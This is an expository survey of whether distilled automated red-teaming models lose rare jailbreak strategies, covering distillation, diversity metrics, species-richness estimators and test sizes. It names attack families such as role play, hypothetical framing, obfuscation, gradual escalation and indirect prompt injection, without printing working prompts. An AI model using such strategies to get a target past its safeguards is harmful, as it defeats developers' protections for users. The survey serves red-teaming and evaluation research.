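# Whether distilled automated red-teamers lose rare attack strategies

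## What is a distilled red-teamer, and what would it mean for it to lose a rare strategy?

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. For large language models, the attacks are mostly adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions or obeying commands hidden in a web page. People wrote these prompts by hand at first, and many still do. Since human effort is expensive, developers also use automated red-teamers, which are models or algorithms that write adversarial prompts. A distilled red-teamer is a model trained to imitate other automated red-teamers. Its developer runs several existing attackers, collects the prompts they write, and trains one cheaper model to write similar ones.

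The original attackers may have many ways of getting around a model's defences, most of which they use only occasionally. If the imitator uses only the few most common ones, the developer will stop hearing about weaknesses that only the rarer methods exposed. This loss is easy to overlook because the imitator will still find failures, and its success rate may even rise.

### Attackers, targets and judges

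An automated test needs an attacker, a target model and a judge, which is a classifier or another language model. In the notation of *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker takes a goal g and writes a prompt p, the target M returns a response y = M(p), and the judge scores y to decide whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is either the share of single attacks that the judge counts as successful or the share of goals for which at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds. These two rates can differ widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, but the model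 failed at least once in all 37 scenarios.

An attack has a goal, a strategy and a wording, and any of them can change while the others stay fixed. One of the harmless goals that Beutel and colleagues used is to make the target urge daily exercise on a user who didn't ask for such advice. An attacker might pursue this goal with either of two strategies: role play, with the target speaking as a sports coach, or hypothetical framing, with the target describing what doctors would advise in an imaginary town. Turning the coach into a gym teacher, or typing everything in capitals, changes only the wording. Making the target announce that the user has won a car, another of their examples, is a different goal, though the strategy may still be role play.

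Automated attackers that have to produce variety tend to produce the easiest kind. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on two attack tools with built-in variety checks that measure differences in wording. One tool's developers had noticed that it satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Beutel and colleagues had earlier found that an attacker that did well on the usual diversity metrics had learned a fairly small set of tactics, so they designed a new measure around "style or tactics". Sorting attacks by goal also misses strategy. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Guarding the Guardrails* that many deployed safety filters rely on lists of harms. Such a list records what unsafe content the model produced, but not how the prompt led the model to produce it.

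There is no natural list of strategies. Giarrusso and colleagues grouped techniques into seven broad families. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to tag the competition's submissions, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They clustered these into nearly a thousand groups, reduced the groups to 27 strategies, and checked the result manually. They found that an average attempt combined about four of the 27. How rare a strategy is therefore depends partly on how finely the list is divided. Simple calculations about rare strategies also rely on each attack having one main label, because otherwise the shares need not add up to 100%.

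### Why developers distil attackers

Researchers distil red-teamers mainly to reduce the computation each attack takes. Many attackers search for a working prompt by proposing one, trying it on the target, keeping what helped and trying again. *KDA* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a distilled model called the Knowledge-Distilled Attacker, reports that several such methods need hundreds to thousands of iterations per attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) adds that optimisation-based attacks often need access to the target's internals and transfer badly to new models.

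Sampling many prompts from a fixed attacker is simpler, but its success depends almost entirely on how many prompts are sampled. In *Red-TTT* (2026), 120 samples per goal from a fixed attacker gave an average success rate of 55.9%. Updating the attacker's weights during each attack raised that to 72.4% but required some extra training for every goal.

A distilled student does its compute-heavy learning once, then writes an attack for each goal in a single pass. Against Llama 2 7B, a target from 2023, Liang and colleagues measured 36.7 seconds per successful attack for their student and between 382 and 1,223 seconds for its three teachers. On Vicuna 7B, which was far easier to attack, two of the three teachers were faster than the student (12.7 and 15.1 seconds against 26.4). Both targets are now dated, but the pattern makes sense, because a student saves the most time when a search would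 be long and little when the first few tries would succeed anyway.

The other attraction is having one attacker instead of many. According to *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026), automation raises throughput but often concentrates on a small set of tactics, which is a reason to combine attackers with different habits. Wallace and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, held that a strong attacker "should not collapse to a single style of attack", because a varied one spares the developer from maintaining many specialised attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning against a changing population of targets rather than by distillation, and it queries a target repeatedly while composing an attack. It still addresses the same need. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), described existing red-teaming approaches as a bottleneck because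 they do not scale.

### How the student learns

In distillation the attackers that supply the examples are the teachers and the model in training is the student. The plainest form is fine-tuning on teacher outputs. The developer collects finished attacks, and the student learns to predict each one word by word (strictly, token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one). Write c for everything that comes before a given position, meaning the goal and the attack so far, and π(a | c) for the probability that the student gives to token a at that point. If the teacher's text continues with token y, the loss is

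−log π(y | c),

which falls as the student puts more probability on the token the teacher happened to write. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) makes the link to distillation in the narrower sense explicit: this loss is what remains of matching the teacher's full probabilities when one sampled token stands in for them.

A second form keeps the full probabilities. If t(a | c) is the probability the teacher gives to token a, the loss becomes

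−Σₐ t(a | c) log π(a | c),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a teacher opens its attacks with one word 94% of the time and with another, which leads into a different strategy, 6% of the time. Any one sampled text contains a single opening. The probabilities contain both, at the right odds, for every example. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) accordingly describes them as a richer signal than text alone.

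Developers of distilled red-teamers often can't train the student to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. A genetic search that mutates and recombines prompts doesn't produce any. Even when the teachers are language models, the standard methods require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, as *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) notes before proposing a way around the restriction. A developer with several kinds of teachers will therefore usually train the student on the text they produce.

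Both forms train the student on histories that a teacher wrote, but in use the student must continue from its own. If it drifts a little in the opening sentence, it has to continue a half-written attack that no teacher produced, which it was not trained to do. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a classic result that a small error rate ε on the teacher's histories can, in the worst case, lead to a total error of order εT² over T steps, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

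On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student generate text and training it to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point in that text. This takes more compute and needs a teacher that can score the student's unfinished text. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* avoided it partly because generating fresh student outputs would have substantially raised the compute for each training step. Developers also have to choose how to penalise a mismatch between student and teacher, and the two usual choices, forward and reverse KL divergence, treat uncommon outputs differently.

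### What pooling does before any training

With several teachers there has to be a standard against which to compare the student. The natural one is the mixture that results from picking a teacher at random in fixed proportions and taking one of its attacks. If teacher k has weight wₖ, and pₖ(s | g) is the share of strategy s among the attacks it writes for goal g, the pooled teachers use strategy s with frequency

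q(s | g) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(s | g),

where the weights add up to one.

Distilling pooled attackers is an unusual kind of multi-teacher distillation because all the teachers answer the same goal. In the on-policy version now common for general-purpose models, training routes each query to the teacher for its domain, as *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) explains, so a mathematics question goes only to the mathematics specialist. Even then, *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that the student can struggle to recover some of its teachers' capabilities. Pooled attackers' strategies share a fixed total probability, so making one more likely leaves less for the others. An uncommon strategy therefore seems harder to preserve, although results on domain specialists cannot confirm this.

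In an invented example, three teachers carry equal weight. The first always uses strategy A, such as role play, the second sometimes uses B, and the third occasionally uses C.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second teacher | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Third teacher | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Pooled teachers | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Strategy C was never common, and pooling has cut its share to a third, because two of the three teachers do not use it at all. To see what this means for a test, take a strategy with share p and draw N attacks independently. Each draw misses the strategy with probability 1 − p, all N miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and so the chance of finding it at least once is

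1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The probability that fifty draws include C is 95% for the third teacher and 64% for the pool. Distillation causes none of this drop, because no student has been trained yet.

A developer who ran 50 attacks with each of the three teachers ran 150 in all, and 150 draws from the pool bring the probability of finding C back to 95%. If one student replaces the three teachers and the test still runs only 50 attacks, even a perfect copy of the pool would miss C about a third of the time, because of the smaller number of attacks rather than any fault in the copying.

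### Retention, and three ways to lose a strategy

Retention separates the student's own contribution from this dilution. It is a strategy's share of the student's attacks divided by its share of the pooled teachers' attacks. C makes up 2% of the pooled attacks, so a student that uses it in 2% of its own attacks has a retention of 1 for C, and one that uses it in 1% has a retention of 0.5. The retention of common strategies reveals little about losses in the tail, which is all the rare strategies together. If B and C both vanished, A's share would rise from 90% to 100%, and its retention would be only 1.11.

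Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a similar name, Attack Diversity Retention, for a different quantity. It measures how widely an attacker's outputs spread after training, relative to before training. A value of 1 means that training did not change the average spread. The measure does not involve teachers or count strategies.

Retention also depends on the goal, because q does. Suppose the pool uses C in 20% of the attacks on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, which is again 2% overall. A student that used C in 2% of the attacks on every goal would have an overall retention of 1, but its retention would be 0.1 on the goals where the teachers used C.

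In the mildest form of loss, the student still uses the strategy, but less often. At a retention of 0.5, fifty draws find C with probability 40%. At 0.1, where the student uses C once in 500 attacks, the probability is 10%, and it takes about 1,500 draws to get back to 95%. More sampling can make up for this loss, and sampling from a student is cheap, but the target's answers and the judge's verdicts cost extra and can easily account for most of the total.

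No amount of sampling will produce a strategy that the model has lost entirely. In practice, total loss is hard to distinguish from extreme rarity, because a language model normally gives every token some probability. A small test also provides almost no evidence of loss, since a perfect copy of the pool would produce fifty attacks without C 36% of the time. If a thousand attacks don't include C, we can be 95% confident that its share is below 0.3% and its retention is below 0.15.

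A student can also keep using a strategy that no longer works. Song and Zheng note that close imitation of a teacher's answer style can leave a gap in the underlying competence. For attackers, this would mean producing prompts that anyone would label role play, in the right proportion, but that lack whatever made the teacher's role play effective. Retention does not measure this loss. Suppose C succeeds 30% of the time for the third teacher and 3% of the time for the student, while its share stays at 2%. The student then produces a successful C attack about 6 times in 10,000. A student that kept the 30% success rate but used C at a tenth of the pool's frequency would succeed with C just as often, so a developer looking for failures would get the same number from either student. The first student nevertheless has a retention of 1, and the second has a retention of 0.1.

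Testing whether a student has lost a strategy takes many attempts, with the teachers and the student attacking the same target, because single outcomes are noisy. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded, many failed against the same model. Attacks on models in the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time, which was among the higher repeat success rates. One failed attack from a student is therefore weak evidence that it has lost the strategy.

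### Seldom tried or seldom successful

How much any of these losses matters depends on why the strategy was rare. A strategy can be rare because attackers hardly ever try it or because it hardly ever succeeds, and the two groups overlap less than one might expect. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, an older and fairly small Italian model, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations. Role play and fiction appeared in 51% of them and succeeded in 15.1% of those cases (105 successes). Techniques that gradually manipulate the context of a conversation appeared in under 15% and succeeded 17.2% of the time (34 successes). With these counts, the two rates are too close to rank, but the students tried role play and fiction three and a half times as often without getting better results. Encoding and obfuscation, used in about a tenth of the conversations, did do worse,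 at 9.4%.

A strategy that has a low success rate against one target may also do well against another. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) tested two strategies of gradual escalation, one starting from coding requests and the other from security questions, on three models from 2024. The security version succeeded more often against Llama 3.1 8B (85.0% to 57.5%), but the coding version succeeded more often against Amazon Nova Pro (77.5% to 44.5%). An attacker that had learned its preferences on the Llama model would seldom have picked the better strategy for the Amazon one. Dziemian and colleagues listed the most successful strategies against newer models for each type of agent (tool use, coding, computer use), and the lists had only one strategy in common.

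A strategy can also be rare because it takes a lot of resources or works poorly on its own. The automated red-teamer in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) seldom chose certain attacks as follow-ups for these reasons. Yet most of its best combinations against a 2024 Llama model included attacks with low individual success rates. A student that dropped such an attack because it was weak alone would also lose the combinations that depend on it.

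So strategy C's 2% share in the example could mean that the third teacher rarely tried C, in which case C might have the highest success rate of any strategy in the pool. It could also mean that the teacher tried C many times with little success. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of every attempt, including failures. In a collection of only successful attacks, a strategy that made up 2% of the attempts and succeeded at the average rate has the same 2% share as one that made up 20% of the attempts and succeeded a tenth as often.

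## How is the diversity of attacks measured, and can the measures see rare strategies?

To calculate retention, somebody has to label every attack with its strategy. Most research on automated red-teamers instead reports measures that a program can compute from the text of the attacks. Some count repeated words, some compare meanings, and some sort attacks into categories. Few of these measures would detect that a student had dropped a strategy with a 1% share.

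### Words and topics

Self-BLEU measures how much an attacker repeats its own phrases. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores how many short word sequences in one text also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's other prompts as the references, so a high score means repetition. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of the two popular kinds of diversity measure for trained attackers. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) used a version that compares single words as its main diversity metric, for consistency with earlier work.

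Self-BLEU improves when an attacker retells the same role-play story with new characters and vocabulary, but it may hardly change when the attacker switches from role play to hypothetical framing and keeps a long standard closing paragraph.

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct tokens in a text divided by the total number of tokens. Liang and colleagues computed it for their student and its three teachers on targets from 2023, and every value was between 61% and 67%. The values are probably this close because fluent English repeats words at a similar rate whichever attacker writes it.

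On the same attackers and targets, the topic diversity ratio ranged from 15% to 61%. This ratio is the number of different topics divided by the number of prompts, with topics assigned by a topic model trained on Wikipedia. It does separate the attackers, but by subject matter rather than strategy. For example, role play in a hospital and role play on a ship count as two topics even though they use the same strategy. The ratio also falls as the sample grows. An attacker with ten topics can score 50% on 20 prompts but no more than 10% on 100.

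Length is a problem for wording measures in general. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared several scores on human and model text and concluded that the scores are not meaningfully comparable when the texts differ in length. A student that writes longer prompts than its teachers could therefore look more or less diverse just because of the length difference. Cutting all texts to the same length is a crude remedy.

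### Distances between embeddings

The usual diversity score is the mean cosine distance between the embeddings of two attacks, taken over all pairs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is a ratio of such means. At each checkpoint, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 goals. If d(g, u) is the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks on goal g after u training updates, then

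ADR(u) = Σ d(g, u) / Σ d(g, 0),

where both sums run over the goals that have at least two valid attacks before and after training. In one run, the average distance was 0.228 before training and 0.137 at the end, which gives an ADR of 0.60. A developer could adapt the ratio to distillation by putting the student's attacks in the numerator and the pooled teachers' attacks in the denominator.

ADR only compares attacks on the same goal, which avoids a serious confound, since changing the goal can affect embedding similarity more than changing the strategy does. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write attacks for 50 goals using specified strategies, then compared the attacks' embeddings. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, attacks that shared both goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. The average was 0.649 when only the strategy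 differed and 0.347 when only the goal differed. Across two embedding models and two strategy lists, changing the goal lowered similarity two to five times as much as changing the strategy.

An attacker can therefore look diverse only because its goals are diverse. To correct for this, Song and colleagues applied a linear transformation to the embeddings to remove the directions that identify the goal. For ADV-LLM, an older attacker, the mean distance across attacks on a standard list of harmful requests dropped from 0.305 to 0.004, so almost all of its apparent variety came from the list. The correction also moved Crescendo, an attacker that escalates over several turns, from first to third in the ranking. Some information about the goal may remain, because the transformation removes only what a linear model could recover.

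Length affects embeddings too. Tava found that, before any training, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. The correlation between distance and length was between −0.18 and −0.28. The attacks grew longer during training, so some of the fall in ADR could have come from length.

Tava therefore added a length-matched version, which sorts pairs of attacks into three bands by their average length. The boundaries split the untrained attacker's pairs into thirds. The measure compares the trained and untrained attackers within each band that has at least 15 pairs from both, and weights the bands by their share of the untrained attacker's pairs. Matching for length raised ADR by 0.07 to 0.09 at the final checks, which removed about a fifth of the apparent loss. The correction is incomplete because the top band has no upper limit,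 and in two of the three runs it held more than nine-tenths of the trained attacker's pairs.

Even a high distance can be misleading. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that earlier attackers trained by reinforcement learning scored relatively well on cosine distance while concentrating on a few hazard categories. The six prompts they print from one such attacker vary in wording and details, but all try to find out where someone lives or is.

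### What an average leaves out

These confounds have partial remedies, but averaging over pairs is a more basic problem for detecting rare strategies. If a strategy makes up 1% of attacks, only about 2% of random pairs include it (1 − 0.99²). The other 98% would look the same if the strategy did not exist.

Suppose the pooled teachers use one strategy in 99% of their attacks on a goal and another in 1%. In the first comparison by Song and colleagues, attacks with the same strategy were 0.283 apart on average, and attacks with different strategies were 0.351 apart. With those values, the pool's mean distance is 0.2843. A student that never used the rare strategy would have a mean distance of 0.283, so its ADR relative to the pool would be 0.995. Even if the rare attacks were twice as far from the common ones as the common ones are from each other, ADR would fall only to 0.98.

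Tava's 95% confidence intervals for ADR were 0.15 to 0.19 wide on average, at least thirty times the 0.005 effect. Their width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of goals, so narrowing them from 0.17 to 0.005 would take about 30,000 goals instead of 26. ADR can detect the broad loss of diversity it was built to measure, but it can't detect the loss of one rare strategy in a test of any practical size.

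### Counting categories

To address the problem they had found, Yun and colleagues used a measure called categorical distance. A classifier puts each prompt into one of 11 hazard categories, or a twelfth for harmless prompts, and the category becomes a vector with one 1 and eleven 0s. The cosine distance between two such vectors is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't, so the mean distance is the share of pairs whose prompts fall into different categories.

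Ecologists call this quantity the Gini–Simpson index. *ASPIRE* (2026) applies it to confirmed vulnerabilities in AI agents, sorted by consequence, by injection method and by where the malicious text was hidden. The result depends heavily on the categories chosen. Hazard categories describe goals, so an attacker that always used role play could still have a high categorical distance. Injection methods are closer to strategies. With either kind of category, one with a 1% share appears in only 2% of pairs.

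Entropy gives rare categories somewhat more weight. If strategy i has share pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and dividing it by the logarithm of the number of possible labels puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Both *ASPIRE* and Tava report it in this form.

Hill numbers put these measures in one family. The Hill number of order r is (Σ pᵢʳ)^(1/(1−r)), and a higher order gives more weight to common strategies. Order 0 is the number of strategies, order 1 is (as a limit) the exponential of the entropy, and order 2 is 1/Σ pᵢ². Each is an effective number of strategies, so an attacker that used five strategies equally often would score 5 on all of them. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses order 1 to compare the range of factual claims that language models make, partly because a model with twice the score is effectively twice as diverse.

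The table applies these measures to the earlier invented pool, in which strategies A, B and C have shares of 90%, 8% and 2%. Both students have lost C entirely. The first uses A 92% of the time and B 8%, while the second uses B 16% of the time, twice its share in the pool.

| Measure | Pool (90/8/2) | First student (92/8/0) | Second student (84/16/0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies (order 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
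| Hill number of order 1 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Hill number of order 2 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| Entropy on a 0–1 scale | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The second student is more diverse than its teachers by every measure except the number of distinct strategies. That number is also the hardest measure to estimate from a sample, because strategies that don't appear in the sample aren't counted.

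*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a measure related to the order-2 number to count how many distinct attack variants a test contains. It breaks each variant into building blocks and discounts variants whose blocks overlap. Ten equally weighted variants with a pairwise overlap of 0.8 count as 1.2 variants instead of 10. This helps prevent superficial variations on one idea from inflating the count, but a variant with little weight still barely affects the result.

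A grid gives rare and common strategies equal weight. The one used by Wang and colleagues has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, such as role play, slang and hypotheticals. Each cell keeps the prompt whose response the judge rated most harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the quality-diversity score (QD-score) is the sum of the ratings. A student that lost one style in every category would lose 14 cells, or 9% of the grid, no matter how rarely its teachers had used that style.

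However, coverage doesn't measure frequency, because one prompt is enough to fill a cell. A student with a retention of 0.1 can match its teachers' coverage if it runs for long enough. The prompt also doesn't have to succeed as an attack. Raw benchmark prompts against Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 target, covered 12% of the grid with a QD-score of 2.2, an average rating of about 0.12 per filled cell. The QD-score combines success and breadth in a single number. Against Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, two attackers both scored about 64, although one covered 58% of the grid and the other 75%.

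A coarse grid can also hide rare strategies by grouping them in the same cells as common ones. Song and colleagues labelled attacks from a list of 397 strategies. In successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ten most common strategies for each target made up only 47–55% of uses.

### Estimating what a sample missed

The number of strategies found depends on how many attacks one examines. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and their solutions also work well for counting attack strategies.

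In another invented example, a developer draws 200 attacks from the pooled teachers and finds 11 strategies, which occur 110, 50, 20, 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. The developer then draws 50 attacks from the student and finds six strategies. Because the samples differ in size, these counts don't by themselves show that the student has lost five strategies.

Rarefaction calculates how many strategies a smaller sample of the pool would have contained. If a strategy occurs k times among N attacks, a random subset of n attacks includes it with probability

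1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the 11 strategies with n = 50 gives about 6.5, so the student's six are about what a perfect copy would produce.

Song and colleagues used the same idea. They shuffled each attacker's successful attacks 80 times and averaged the number of distinct strategies after each attack, which let them compare attackers at equal numbers of successes. The correction also matters for other text measures. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the entropy of the agents' vocabulary depended on the amount of text, and that rarefaction to a common number of tokens greatly weakened this dependence.

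Equal sample sizes do not always make a comparison fair, because the same number of draws may capture most of one model's output and much less of another's. *What and Whose Knowledge?* therefore also estimates how completely each sample covers its source. Rarefaction can only estimate diversity for samples smaller than the one in hand, and *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) notes that no unbiased estimator exists for larger ones.

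The Good–Turing estimate covers part of what lies beyond the sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. It estimates the unseen mass, which is the combined share of all strategies that have not appeared yet:

unseen mass ≈ (number of strategies seen exactly once) / (number of attacks).

In the example this is 4/200, so about 2% of the pool's further attacks should use a strategy not yet on the list. The estimate works because strategies seen once are rare enough that they could easily have been missed, and others like them probably were. It is accurate on average, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The estimate from a single sample can still be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a general bound that, for 200 draws, guarantees only that the true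 share of attacks using unseen strategies has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its expected value by 12 percentage points.

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of strategies instead of their share. With S strategies observed, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, it is

S + f₁² / (2f₂).

Here that gives 11 + 16/4 = 15, so at least four strategies probably remain unseen. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies the method to catalogues of medieval chant, stresses that Chao estimates are lower bounds. They can also change a lot with little new data when samples are small. If one more attack repeated a strategy seen only once so far, f₁ and f₂ would both become 3 and the estimate would drop to 12.5. A simpler estimator, reviewed in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025), divides the observed number of strategies by one minus the Good–Turing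 estimate. It gives only 11.2 because it in effect treats the strategies as equally common, which they clearly aren't.

Suppose the developer also draws 200 attacks from the student and finds five strategies, which occur 150, 40, 6, 2 and 2 times. Because none occurs exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero and Chao1 is 5, so the sample seems to include every strategy the student uses. We would expect the same result if the student had lost the rare strategies. Both estimates describe only the attacker that produced the sample, so the developer can find evidence of loss only by comparing the student with the pool.

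The same caution applies to a promising idea from software testing. *STADS* (2018) treats the behaviours that random test inputs trigger as species and uses Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input reveals a new one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if testing has found no errors, this estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. In red-teaming, the bound would apply only to further attacks from the same red-teamer. A student that keeps using a few strategies would produce a low bound even for a target that its teachers could still break.

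Researchers have begun to use these estimators on language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a smoothed form of Good–Turing to estimate how much of a model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its outputs, such as theorems it could name if queried more times. The same calculation would estimate how many strategies an attacker can produce but has not yet used. Red-teaming research uses rarefaction, as in *CoFiBreak*, but Good–Turing and Chao estimates of attack strategies don't seem to be widely used.

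### How many attacks a test needs

Setting the earlier formula for finding a strategy at least once, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, equal to 95% gives

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A strategy with a 1% share takes 299 attacks, one with 0.5% takes 598, and one with 0.1% takes 2,995. At each of Tava's checkpoints the attacker wrote 208 attacks. If these were independent, a strategy with a 1% share would be missing from 12% of such sets even if training had changed nothing.

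To have a 95% chance of seeing all of ten strategies that each make up 1% of attacks, the developer needs about 530 attacks. Detecting that the student uses a strategy less often than the pool does takes far more. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs nearly 5,000 attacks from the student and as many from the pool.

These figures assume independent draws, but attacks on the same goal are not independent when the choice of strategy depends on the goal. Suppose teachers use a strategy on only a tenth of goals. A test with ten randomly chosen goals has a 35% chance of including none of those goals, no matter how many attacks it runs on each. With 30 goals, the chance is 4%.

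Testing the tail as a group takes far fewer attacks than testing each strategy separately. In the example with 200 attacks from each side, six strategies each make up no more than 1% of the combined 400 attacks. The pool used these strategies eight times and the student never did. If both used them equally often, each of the eight attacks would be equally likely to come from either side, and the chance of all eight coming from the pool would be 1 in 256. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the student's tail has shrunk, but can't tell which particular strategies it has lost.

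### Errors in the labels

All of the counts above assume correct labels, and with thousands of attacks, labeling is automated. Tava compared each successful attack with seven short descriptions in embedding space and assigned the nearest one, or "Other" if none was similar enough. None of the more than 6,000 successes in the reported totals was labeled "Other". If an attacker had invented an eighth strategy, its attacks might well have been labeled as one of the seven. Attacks that combined strategies also received only one label. Because the labels came from the same embedding model as ADR, they aren't independent evidence of what changed.

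Song and colleagues used a more careful procedure. For each turn of a conversation, an embedding model selected the 20 nearest of the 397 strategies. A language model then chose any that applied and had to quote a passage as evidence. Requiring a quotation stops the language model from inventing text, though it can still misread a real passage. It also can't label a strategy outside those 20, which are selected using the kind of embedding that, in their own experiment, depended heavily on the goal.

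Wang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the labeller by having a different language model relabel the attack styles. The QD-scores of three attackers on three targets fell by 2% to 14%, and the ranking of the attackers stayed the same. This is reassuring for comparing whole methods but less so for tracking a single rare style, which accounts for 9% of the grid, because changing the labeller sometimes changed the total score by more than 9%.

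Small labelling error rates distort the measured shares of rare strategies the most. Suppose a strategy makes up 1% of the attacks in the pool, and the labeller recognises 90% of its uses but also wrongly reports it in 2% of other attacks. The measured share in the pool is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. In a student that never uses the strategy, the measured share is 2%, so retention appears to be 0.69 when it is actually zero. Scattered mistakes on a long list of strategies also create labels that occur only once, which inflate both the Good–Turing estimate and Chao1.

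If the error rates are known, the true share can be recovered as

(measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Estimating a false-positive rate of 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 hand-checked attacks. It takes less work to check only the attacks in which the labeller reported the rare strategy, which would be about 144 in a sample of 5,000 from the pool. This removes the false positives. Any uses the labeller missed remain uncounted, but they do not change the retention if it misses the same proportion in the student's attacks as in the teachers'.

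## Which rare strategies reach the student's training data?

Retention compares a student's attacks with those of its pooled teachers, but the student learns from a finite set of attacks that the developer has sampled from that pool, filtered and sorted. If no example of a strategy remains after those steps, the student will use it only if its base model already did, however well the training goes.

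### Too few samples

Suppose the developer draws M attacks from the pool and trains on all of them. A strategy with share q is absent from this training set with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. A realistic value for M is 600, the number of attacks Liang and colleagues collected from their three teachers. With 600 attacks, Strategy C from the running example, which has a 2% share, would have 12 examples on average and about a 1 in 180,000 chance of having none.

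Sampling becomes a problem when a strategy's share q is near 1/M, where the expected number of examples falls to one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses this threshold to explain how rare events vanish from generated data. With 600 examples, the threshold is a share of 0.17%, and a strategy that rare has a 37% chance of being missing from the training set. If the pool has ten such strategies, the training set will lack three or four on average. With 3,000 examples, each has less than a 1% chance of being missing.

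### Keeping only the attacks that worked

A developer who wants an effective student will usually discard failed attacks. If strategy s makes up a share qₛ of the attempts and succeeds at rate aₛ, its share of the successful attacks is

qₛ aₛ / Σⱼ qⱼ aⱼ.

Filtering multiplies each strategy's share of the pool by its success rate divided by the pool's average success rate. Suppose strategies A and B each succeed half the time and C succeeds 5% of the time.

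| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts | 450 | 40 | 1 |
| Share of successful attacks | 91.6% | 8.1% | 0.2% |

C now has a 29% chance of not appearing in any of the 600 training examples. To collect 600 successes, the developer runs about 1,220 attacks. About 24 of them use C, and on average just over one of those succeeds. Even a student that copied the filtered data perfectly would have a retention of 0.1 for C.

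Filtering nearly eliminates rare strategies that seldom work, but it increases the share of those that often work. If C succeeded 90% of the time, for example, filtering would raise its share to 3.5%.

The few C attacks that pass the filter are also the least reliable examples. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attacks, about 2% of the accepted A attacks and more than a quarter of the accepted C attacks are failures.

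*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) gives direct evidence that successful attacks are less varied than attempts. The experiments used reinforcement learning, but in each iteration the attacker first wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals, and Tava recorded which ones succeeded. The successful attacks were closer together in embedding space than all valid attacks on the same goals. This difference was already present in the first iteration, before the attacker had learned anything from its successes, so selection alone explains it. The distances don't identify which strategies became scarcer, and all the results depend on one judge and one embedding model.

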